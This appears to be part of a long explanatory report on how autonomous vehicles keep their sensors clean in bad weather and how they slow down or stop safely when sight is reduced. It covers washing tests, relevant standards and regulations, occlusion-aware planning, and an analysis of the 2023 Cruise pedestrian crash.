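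Spray from a vehicle close ahead is harder to deal with. *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021) reports that even an active cleaning system could not keep the view clear at short distances, because spray constantly hit the windscreen. If a wipe takes half a second and the glass stays clear enough to use for one second afterwards, the camera has a usable view only two-thirds of the time. Wiping faster would help, and so would dropping back out of the spray. In the spray tests, radar continued to detect the vehicle ahead.

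### How much a two-second wash removes

Mud that has dried onto the window needs washer fluid. At a Korean vehicle-testing institute, Son and colleagues measured how well a short wash removes dirt. They sprayed 3.5 grams of a dirt mixture onto a lidar window, washed it for one second at low pressure, blew air across it for one second, and calculated from photographs how much of the dirty area was now clean. The mixtures contained 10%, 30% or 50% of one of five powders: test dusts from Arizona, Japan and Korea, kaolin clay, and cement. They also tried artificial bird droppings and fired crickets at the window with an air gun.

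The wash cleared at least 94.5% of the area for all five powders when the dirt was still wet and contained no more than 30% powder. Thicker or drier dirt was much harder to remove. Raising the concentration of the Korean dust from 10% to 50% lowered the share removed by about 76 percentage points, averaged over wet and dry samples. Drying the artificial bird droppings under a heater for five minutes lowered the share removed by 62 points. The wash removed almost none of the 50% kaolin mixture, even when it was wet.

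These results favour washing before mud dries. A second wash removed much more of several stubborn mixtures, so it makes sense for a vehicle to wash again if the first wash fails. Son and colleagues used weak, fixed settings to compare kinds of dirt, so commercial systems with higher pressure may do better. They measured how much of a sample window was clean, not how well a lidar detected objects through it.

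### Fluid, time and ice

Fluid running over a lens during a wash blurs the image. At 100 km/h, a vehicle travels 56 metres during a two-second cycle like the one in the Korean test. The vehicle can limit the risk by cleaning cameras with overlapping views one at a time. It can also delay a wash until it has crossed a junction, unless the lens is already too dirty to be useful.

The vehicle also has to carry enough washer fluid. Suppose a robotaxi with 13 cameras and 4 lidars uses 20 millilitres to wash each sensor. Washing all 17 takes 340 millilitres, so a five-litre tank is enough for 14 full washes. On a slushy road that requires a full wash every ten minutes, the tank would be empty in under two and a half hours. Washing only the dirty sensors would make the fluid last longer, provided the vehicle can detect which ones are dirty.

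In freezing weather, water from the washer can freeze onto the sensor. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International describes a system from the parts supplier Röchling Automotive that is meant to reduce this risk by keeping each wash as short as possible. Antifreeze in the fluid also helps, but slush dilutes it and makes it less effective.

Heaters are better at preventing ice than removing it. A layer of ice 1 mm thick on a window of 10 square centimetres weighs about 0.9 grams, and warming it from −10 °C and melting it takes roughly 330 joules. A 10-watt heater needs at least 33 seconds to do this, and longer in practice because the wind carries heat away. A car at 50 km/h covers more than 450 metres in that time. If the heater melts only the layer touching the glass, a wiper or the wind may clear the rest sooner. A heater that is already on when slush arrives may keep it from freezing.

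Other methods use no fluid. Some devices shake drops off a lens with rapid vibrations. Sabry and colleagues say one such device costs over 100 euros per camera, and note that water-repellent sprays need frequent reapplication. Son and colleagues consider wipers the most effective way to remove dirt, but say questions remain about their installation cost, appearance and durability.

### A test standard without a pass mark

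Since September 2024, manufacturers have had an international standard, ISO 24650, for comparing cleaning systems. Its final draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Sensors for automated driving under adverse weather conditions* (2024), describes a test that uses three photographs of the sensor's front surface, taken when it is clean, when it is dirty, and after a cleaning cycle. Dirt particles scatter light, so software can measure the dirty area in each photograph. If mud covers 80% of the surface before cleaning and 4% afterwards, the system has cleared 95% of the dirty area.

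The draft covers dust and mud, frost and snow, and mist and rain. It omits insects, because testers would find it hard to apply them evenly, and continuous rain, because they could judge the result only from inside the sensor. It also excludes the airflow around the sensor and any direct measure of how well the sensor works after cleaning. ISO says a single rule for "how clean is enough" would be hard to set because sensors are changing quickly and have different jobs.

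That is a reasonable explanation, but it means a high score doesn't show whether the vehicle can drive safely. Suppose the remaining 4% is a vertical streak on a lidar window that covers 120 degrees. The streak would block about 5 degrees, a strip more than 3 metres wide at 40 metres. The same amount of dirt scattered in tiny specks might only weaken the echoes. The draft lets testers assess particular areas of the window separately, which would help them find such a streak.

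### What Waymo and Aurora have disclosed

Waymo's public accounts describe its cleaning hardware but not how well it performs. In 2024, Waymo said it had added preventive measures for every sensor on its sixth-generation system, and that it could change the cleaning equipment for vehicles in colder climates. The Verge's *Is Waymo ready for winter?*, from October 2025, reports that tiny mechanical wipers clear snow from the roof lidar and more powerful heaters defrost all the sensors. That month, Waymo said automated cleaning lets a vehicle keep carrying riders "without needing to pull over". In February 2026, Waymo again mentioned built-in camera cleaning.

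Aurora's *Capability spotlight* (2023) states that nozzles on each sensor blast it with high-pressure air and washer fluid, "completely cleaning each lens in milliseconds". Two images taken moments apart in light rain show a blurred view and then a sharp one, which makes it plausible that the system clears water quickly. However, light rain is the easiest case, and the article describes no comparable test with dried mud or ice. It does include an image from a camera blocked by ice, which Aurora calls unusable until cleaned.

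Aurora's second-generation hardware, unveiled in July 2026, has an updated system that cleans the sensors with small jets of water and air (Dnistran, in *Aurora's New Autonomous Truck Hardware Is Designed To Last One Million Miles*). Aurora says it has toughened the hardware against abrasive dust, rain and extreme temperatures. Over a million miles, preventing scratches on the sensor windows may matter as much as washing them.

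Neither company appears to have published how much fluid its vehicles use, how often a wash fails, or how long cleaning takes for different kinds of dirt. No independent trial of either system appears to exist. The companies may well have good results, but outsiders can't compare them with the Korean or Austrian tests.

### What no washer can remove

Washing doesn't repair a scratched or cracked window, and a wiper dragging grit across the surface can make the damage worse. Washers also can't remove a traffic cone from the bonnet or a strapped-on load that hangs over a camera. Aurora sends a member of staff when one of its trucks needs hands-on help, such as for a burst tyre, according to TTNews' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026).

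Snow can also hide the road scene from a clean sensor. In SlashGear's *Waymo's Next Big Test Is Coming*, Phil Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that robotaxis may struggle with partly covered signs and lane markings unless they have been trained on such examples.

### Two winters of driving in snow

In the winter of 2025–26, Waymo was still testing in several of the snowy cities it planned to serve. PhillyVoice's *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall* (2026) reported that its cars in Philadelphia drove themselves with a person at the wheel. Westword reported that Waymo's public opening in Denver had slipped from "early in 2026" to later in the year, and Denver7 described the city's winter as not very snowy.

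On 3 March Waymo released videos of its cars in winter weather in six locations. The Philadelphia clip shows a freshly ploughed street with a light dusting of snow, while those from New York, Denver and Detroit show harder conditions. The videos are good evidence that the cars can drive in some snow. But Waymo chose the clips, and they don't show how often ice blocked a sensor or a person had to take over.

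In January 2026, forecasters expected an ice storm to bring up to an inch of ice to Atlanta, where Waymo already carried passengers without a driver. On the Friday before the storm, Waymo had not changed its service but said it would adjust as needed, while its competitor May Mobility said it would suspend operations if necessary (AJC's *Robotaxis are all over Atlanta* (2026)). It is unclear how any ice affected the vehicles' sensors.

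The winter of 2026–27 should be more informative. By August, driverless Waymo vans had been carrying employees around Denver for more than a month (Chuang, 2026, *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"*), and Waymo has since opened the service to the public. It also began fully driverless tests in downtown Detroit in October (Kast and Grainer, 2026, *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*). Tesla is bringing its camera-only robotaxis to the Detroit area, and WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) presents the coming season as a test of both approaches. Waymo also plans to operate in Toronto. Experts cited by Hughes (2026, *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?*) think it can overcome problems with snow, but only with more time and training data.

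As of early December 2026, there are no published results from the new season, and when they come they will probably not cover some of the worst weather. Waymo has acknowledged that in some conditions any driver should stay off the road, the Star Tribune reported. In late November it paused its San Francisco Bay Area service ahead of a forecast storm, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). That pause may have had more to do with flooding or power cuts than with dirty sensors. But if a company also suspends service before heavy snow, a low number of blocked sensors that winter could reflect the pauses as much as good wipers and heaters. A fair assessment would need the hours each vehicle drove in snow and the hours it spent parked because of snow.

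## Driving with reduced sight, and stopping safely

A company can keep its vehicles parked when it expects a storm, but slush or fog may arrive during a trip. If washing doesn't clear the sensors, the vehicle has to drive with reduced sight or stop.

A fail-safe system responds to a fault by going to a safe state, which for a road vehicle usually means standing still. A fail-operational system keeps working for a while, perhaps at reduced performance. An airliner has to be fail-operational because it can't stop in mid-air, and a driverless car needs some of the same ability. A car braking firmly from 100 km/h travels about 77 metres before it stops, and it has to keep steering over that distance. If the nearest safe stopping place is a kilometre away, the car has to keep driving for a minute at 60 km/h.

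### From slowing down to stopping in lane

Before stopping, a vehicle that has lost part of its view can slow down until its remaining detection range is long enough for its speed. It can also avoid manoeuvres that need the lost view, so a car with mud on its left rear camera would stay in its lane instead of moving left. If a driver is on board, the system can hand over control. Otherwise the vehicle can pull over or, as a last resort, stop in its lane.

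Under United Nations Regulation 157, the system must ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects a failure that keeps it from meeting the requirements, and it must make the warning more urgent within 4 seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the system stops the vehicle in a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which normally begins no earlier than 10 seconds after the first request. Until then the system keeps driving, though it may slow down. A car at a steady 100 km/h covers 278 metres in those 10 seconds, so the sensors that still work must provide enough of a view for the car to keep driving.

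In a severe failure, the system may begin stopping at once. Under the regulation, a single sensor failure is severe only if something else affects safe operation. One muddy camera would therefore probably lead to an ordinary handover, while freezing spray over all the forward sensors could justify an immediate stop.

A robotaxi has no driver to take over. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Cruise (2024) included the scale of "degraded states" that its robotaxis used:

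| State | Remaining ability | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full, with a harmless fault | Carry on until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Enough to finish the trip under tighter limits | Finish the trip, then return to the depot |
| 3 | Reduced enough to put safe driving at risk | Pull over at the side of the road and park |
| 4 | Part of the main driving system lost | Slow gradually on the backup system, steering clear of places such as junctions |
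| 5 | Main driving system lost entirely | Stop quickly in the lane |

The scale ranks a fault by how well the car can still drive, whichever part has failed. The worst faults leave a car barely able to drive, so it can't go looking for a lay-by and has to stop in a worse place. It is therefore better to pull over early, while the sensors still provide some view.

In 2023, Aurora described a similar sequence for its driverless trucks. The software continually assesses the range and quality of the sensor data. If they get worse, the truck alerts a command centre and slows down, and in severe cases it finds a safe place to wait out the storm.

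### A speed that fits the view

How far a vehicle should slow down follows from a simple rule: it must be able to stop within the stretch of road that its sensors have found to be clear. If v is its speed, t its reaction time, a its braking deceleration and D the clear distance, then

vt + v²/(2a) ≤ D.

The first term is the distance the vehicle covers before the brakes act, and the second is its braking distance. Regulation 157's table of minimum forward detection ranges assumes braking at 5 m/s². The regulation doesn't give a reaction time, but assuming half a second closely reproduces most of the table.

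| Speed | Stopping distance with t = 0.5 s and a = 5 m/s² | Minimum range in Regulation 157 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 36 m | 46 m |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 60 m |
| 100 km/h | 91 m | 90 m |
| 120 km/h | 128 m | 130 m |
| 130 km/h | 148 m | 150 m |

The figure for 60 km/h is more generous and would allow a reaction time of about 1.1 seconds.

Because braking distance grows with the square of speed, a vehicle that loses half its detection range can keep more than half its speed. If fog cuts the range from 150 metres to 75, the table still allows 90 km/h. But weather that reduces visibility often makes the road slippery too. With a range of 60 metres and snow that limits braking to 2 m/s², the safe speed is about 52 km/h instead of 80. The regulation requires the system to adapt its maximum speed to its actual detection range and braking ability.

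In a city, the clear distance often depends more on parked vehicles than on the sensors. Suppose a pedestrian may step out from behind a van 10 metres ahead. With the same reaction time and braking, the car can stop in time only at 28 km/h or less. At 40 km/h it would hit the pedestrian at about 32 km/h. At 50 km/h it would have only 3 metres left to brake and would hit them at about 46 km/h.

A human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would have to pass the van at 18 km/h, which few drivers do. An automated system's faster reaction is an advantage here, though it depends on the software recognising the pedestrian at once.

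The rule also assumes that whatever appears ahead is standing still or crossing the road. On a single-track lane, an oncoming car covers part of the same clear distance, so each driver should be able to stop within half of it.

### Planning for someone who may not be there

To apply the rule to the space hidden behind a van, the planning software needs to treat that space as possibly occupied. Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer describe one method in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018). The software uses the sensors' field of view and a map to find the edges of the observed area, and assumes that a road user may be hidden at each edge. Because that road user's position and speed are unknown, the software uses a range of possible values. It then calculates all the space the road user could reach over the next few seconds, and checks whether the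 car's planned path stays out of that space or lets the car stop safely.

Suppose a car at 50 km/h is 10 metres from the point where a pedestrian could emerge from behind a van. The car is 4.5 metres long, so it takes 1.04 seconds to get fully past that point. A pedestrian moving at 2 m/s covers 2.1 metres in that time. If the car passes 1 metre from the van, the two could collide, so the car has to slow down. If it passes 2.5 metres from the van, it will be past before the pedestrian reaches its path. Moving over can work as well as braking, provided the other side of the road is clear.

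Each new scan reduces what the software has to assume. Once the sensors have found a patch of pavement empty, a pedestrian can enter it only from its edges, so the space that might be occupied grows back only at walking or running speed.

Critics object that a car that always assumes the worst will hardly move. On a street lined with parked cars, any gap might hide a child. If the car passes 1 metre from the gaps and the child can run at 4 m/s, the child could be in front of it after a quarter of a second, before the brakes have begun to act, so no speed is safe under that assumption. Trautman and Krause described a related problem in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), where a robot in a dense crowd finds every path unsafe and stops. But their robot could detect the people around it, so it could keep moving by predicting that they would make room. A planner can't assume that a hidden child will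 do the same, because the child may not have noticed the car.

One answer is to limit what the software has to assume. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye argued that no car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash. They proposed that a car should instead never cause a crash, given reasonable assumptions about other road users, including those it can't yet detect. This guarantee depends on the assumptions being correct. For example, assuming that pedestrians move no faster than 2 m/s covers someone walking briskly but not a running child.

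A planner can also weigh each danger by its probability and severity. It could accept a tiny chance of a low-speed collision but slow down sharply outside a school. This avoids freezing, but the developer needs reliable figures for how often people emerge from such gaps, and a mistake in those figures could go unnoticed for years because the event is rare. A sensible design might use probabilities to choose a comfortable speed and a bounded worst case to cap it.

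### An unseen car at 150 km/h

Regulation 157 limits the worst case a car must plan for when changing lanes. The car must allow for an unseen vehicle just beyond its rearward detection range, travelling at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower.

In an ordinary lane change, the car may not force the approaching vehicle to brake harder than 3 m/s², with braking starting 0.4 seconds into the manoeuvre. The gap must also never be shorter than the distance the car itself travels in one second. If v is the car's speed and Δv the difference between the two speeds, the rearward range it needs is

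0.4Δv + Δv²/(2 × 3) + v × 1 second.

On a motorway with a limit of 120 km/h, the unseen vehicle is doing 150 km/h, which gives these ranges:

| Speed of the car changing lanes | Rearward range needed |
|---|---|
| 120 km/h | 48 m |
| 100 km/h | 65 m |
| 80 km/h | 93 m |
| 60 km/h | 131 m |

Slowing down is the right response to a shorter view ahead, but it makes changing lanes harder because an unseen vehicle approaching from behind closes the gap faster. If fog shortens the view both ahead and behind, a car in the fast lane may do better to change lanes before slowing down.

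The 160 km/h cap keeps the rule practical, but on a stretch of German autobahn without a speed limit, a car may approach from behind at 200 km/h. A car changing lanes at 100 km/h would then need a rearward range of about 168 metres, rather than the 81 metres the rule requires.

### When the hidden space moves with the car

The same planning method can treat the area behind a patch of mud as possibly occupied, but some of its usual responses no longer work. When a van 10 metres ahead blocks the view, the car can still see 10 metres of clear road to stop in. If mud blocks the whole forward view, the car can see no clear road, so the speed rule gives a safe speed of zero. The car can't stop instantly, so it has to rely on its last clear recording. If it was following the speed rule when the mud landed, that recording showed enough empty road for it to stop.

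How well this works depends on how quickly the car detects the blockage and on who can enter the road before it stops. Stopping takes about 2.2 seconds and 11 metres from 30 km/h, and about 6 seconds from 100 km/h. On a motorway with no pedestrians and a central barrier, a recording 6 seconds old may still be a fair guide to stationary obstacles, though the vehicle ahead may have braked. On a busy street, someone can step off the kerb within 2 seconds.

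Edging forward doesn't help either, though it can let a car see past a parked van at a junction. The car has to turn instead, as the Automotive Research Center's off-road vehicle did.

The lane limits how far a car can turn to see past a blockage. If the blockage is 3 degrees wide, a car at 50 km/h could steer 3 degrees off course for a second, which would move it about 70 centimetres sideways. That just about fits within a lane, but the car would have to repeat it every few seconds. Seeing past a blockage 30 degrees wide would require a turn that takes the car off the road.

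A cyclist riding alongside at the same speed can stay in the blocked area indefinitely, so the software can't rule the cyclist out by waiting. For the rest of the trip, it has to assume that someone may be there and avoid every turn across that space.

### When stopping adds danger

The term "minimal risk condition" suggests more safety than its definition requires. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that SAE requires only a "stable stopped" condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The risk doesn't have to be the lowest possible, and people outside the vehicle may bear much of it.

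Robotaxis blocked traffic and interfered with emergency crews many times in San Francisco in 2023. Koopman describes the resulting tension between Cruise and the city, and cites a news report of a long line of stationary Cruise cars in the North Beach district. He doesn't attribute these incidents to blocked sensors, but they show that a car can be safe for its passengers and still delay emergency crews.

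Bad weather could stop many of a fleet's vehicles at once, which is a common-cause failure. If a snowstorm strands 100 robotaxis and the company has 10 recovery teams, each needing half an hour per car, recovering them all takes 5 hours. Traffic caused by the first stranded cars would slow the teams down. Staggering the stops would help, as would sending the remaining cars home when the first ones report trouble. Aurora says it works with customers to plan trips for clear weather, which avoids some of these stops but not those caused by a sudden storm.

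Stopping in lane can be more dangerous than driving slowly. Suppose fog limits everyone's view to 50 metres, and a human driver approaches the automated car from behind at 100 km/h, which is much too fast. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². If the automated car has stopped in the lane, the driver hits it at about 94 km/h. If it is moving at 60 km/h, the gap closes by about 29 metres before the driver has slowed to the same speed, and there is no collision. The automated car can itself stop within 50 metres from 60 km/h, so it is safer to keep going until it can leave the road.

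An automated vehicle may need the failed sensor to leave the road. Regulation 157 allows a lane change only if no failure limits the system's ability to make it safely. Otherwise, the vehicle must stop in its current lane. Mud on one side can therefore force it to stop there, possibly in front of a truck, instead of on the hard shoulder.

The requirements for moving onto the hard shoulder are easier to meet than those for an ordinary lane change. The system may assume that traffic on the shoulder travels at no more than 80 km/h and expect it to brake at up to 3.7 m/s². An automated vehicle travelling at 60 km/h would then need to detect traffic about 15 metres behind it, which a short-range sensor could do. In worsening weather, the vehicle could prepare by moving into the lane beside the shoulder while its side sensors still work.

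### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco worsened a pedestrian's injuries while trying to reach a minimal risk condition. She was crossing against the signal and had paused in the next lane when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

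Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, found no evidence of a sensor, computer or software fault behind the crash. Its review, which Cruise published in partly redacted form, makes it possible to compare the recordings with what the software did with them:

| What the sensors recorded | What the software did |
|---|---|
| The Nissan approaching the pedestrian in the next lane | Tracked both, but didn't consider that they might collide |
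| The pedestrian landing in the robotaxi's lane | Classified her only intermittently, then braked because the space ahead was occupied |
| An impact, with only her raised leg in the lidars' view just beforehand | Relied on an inaccurate track of her position and registered a collision at the side of the car |
| Her feet and lower legs, in a side camera's view throughout | Detected the legs briefly but didn't classify or track them |
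| A wheel spinning as her body resisted the car's movement | Kept driving until a mismatch between the wheels triggered a stop 2 seconds later |

Occlusion did contribute. Just before the impact, the pedestrian was so close that most of her was hidden from the lidars, which Koopman attributes to the vehicle's own bodywork. Without consistent detections, the collision software wrongly placed her beside the car. Because of this error, the car responded as if to a side collision and pulled over, instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal collision would have triggered. Exponent concluded that her intermittent classification made no difference at this stage, because the software treated any object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian.

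The side camera still recorded her legs once she was under the car, but the software failed to use that information. The map also had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so although the robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, the software kept looking for another place to pull over.

Cruise paid for the review, and Koopman advises readers to assume that it shows the company in the best possible light. Its findings about the camera and the map are more credible because they count against Cruise. Exponent's conclusion that the first impact may have been unavoidable deserves more caution because it favours Cruise. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian only by commanding the brakes the moment she landed in its lane, 6.6 metres ahead.

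Koopman uses the same figures to argue that the car had time to stop, and faults it for not responding to the danger in the next lane. Under the speed rule, a car with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 5 m/s² can stop within 6.6 metres from about 21 km/h, but the robotaxi was travelling at 30 km/h. Stopping from that speed would have needed an almost perfect reaction. But the car had already been tracking a person standing in traffic for several seconds, and slowing down then would have made the collision easier to avoid.

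The second movement was much easier to prevent. The car had already stopped, and its software had registered a collision with something that might be a person. Koopman argues that a vehicle shouldn't move again until it has established where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath it. Remote staff connected to the car within about 5 seconds of the impact, so even a short wait would have given them a chance to intervene. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have pushed Cruise towards having its cars pull over quickly.

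In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the company said the defect made cars try to pull over after some collisions when they should have stayed where they were.

### What UN Regulation 185 adds

Regulation 157 covers only automated lane keeping, while UN Regulation 185 covers automated driving systems in general, including driverless ones. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted Regulation 185 on 24 June 2026 and that it was expected to take effect in about a month.

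The official notice gives a later date, around 30 January 2027. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries concerned six months to object, and the regulation will enter into force at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them do. As of early December 2026, it is not yet in force.

The new regulation covers cars, vans, buses, trucks and some light vehicles. It relies less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring on the road, and a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk (UN News, 2026). For a blocked sensor, this probably means that the manufacturer must decide how slowly the vehicle should drive and when it should stop, and then defend those choices to the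 approval authority.

When a vehicle can't continue, the regulation calls for a fallback to a "mitigated risk condition", a term that, unlike the one it replaced, doesn't suggest the remaining risk is as low as possible. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a car-security company's summary of a parallel set of global rules, explains that when a driver is on board, the system must check that the driver is ready before handing over, and must bring the vehicle to a safe, controlled state if nobody responds.

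Negotiators are still discussing when a fallback should begin and what should follow it. A British paper from September, summarised by the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, lists faults, collisions, failed handovers and leaving the operational design domain among the reasons for a fallback. Mud on a lens might count as a fault, and thick fog as leaving the domain. The paper also raises questions about how to define the resulting condition and assess its risk. In another proposal, four countries and a road-safety group want the system to start the fallback immediately if there isn't enough time for a handover. That would matter if spray covered the sensors two seconds before the vehicle reached an obstacle.

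Manufacturers may also not have to report when a vehicle stops in an unsafe place. In April, SAE pointed out that the draft regulation required them to report a failure to reach the mitigated risk condition, but not a stop in an unsafe place, a term it didn't define (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). Under that draft, a robotaxi that stopped across a fire station's exit could count as a successful stop. It is unclear whether the final text closed this gap. Official guidance on interpreting the regulation is due for a possible vote in March 2027.

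China's mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A level 3 system drives itself but may ask the person on board to take over. If that person fails to do so, the system must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre and be able to change lanes to complete it. The vehicle will need a working view to the side and rear to change lanes safely.
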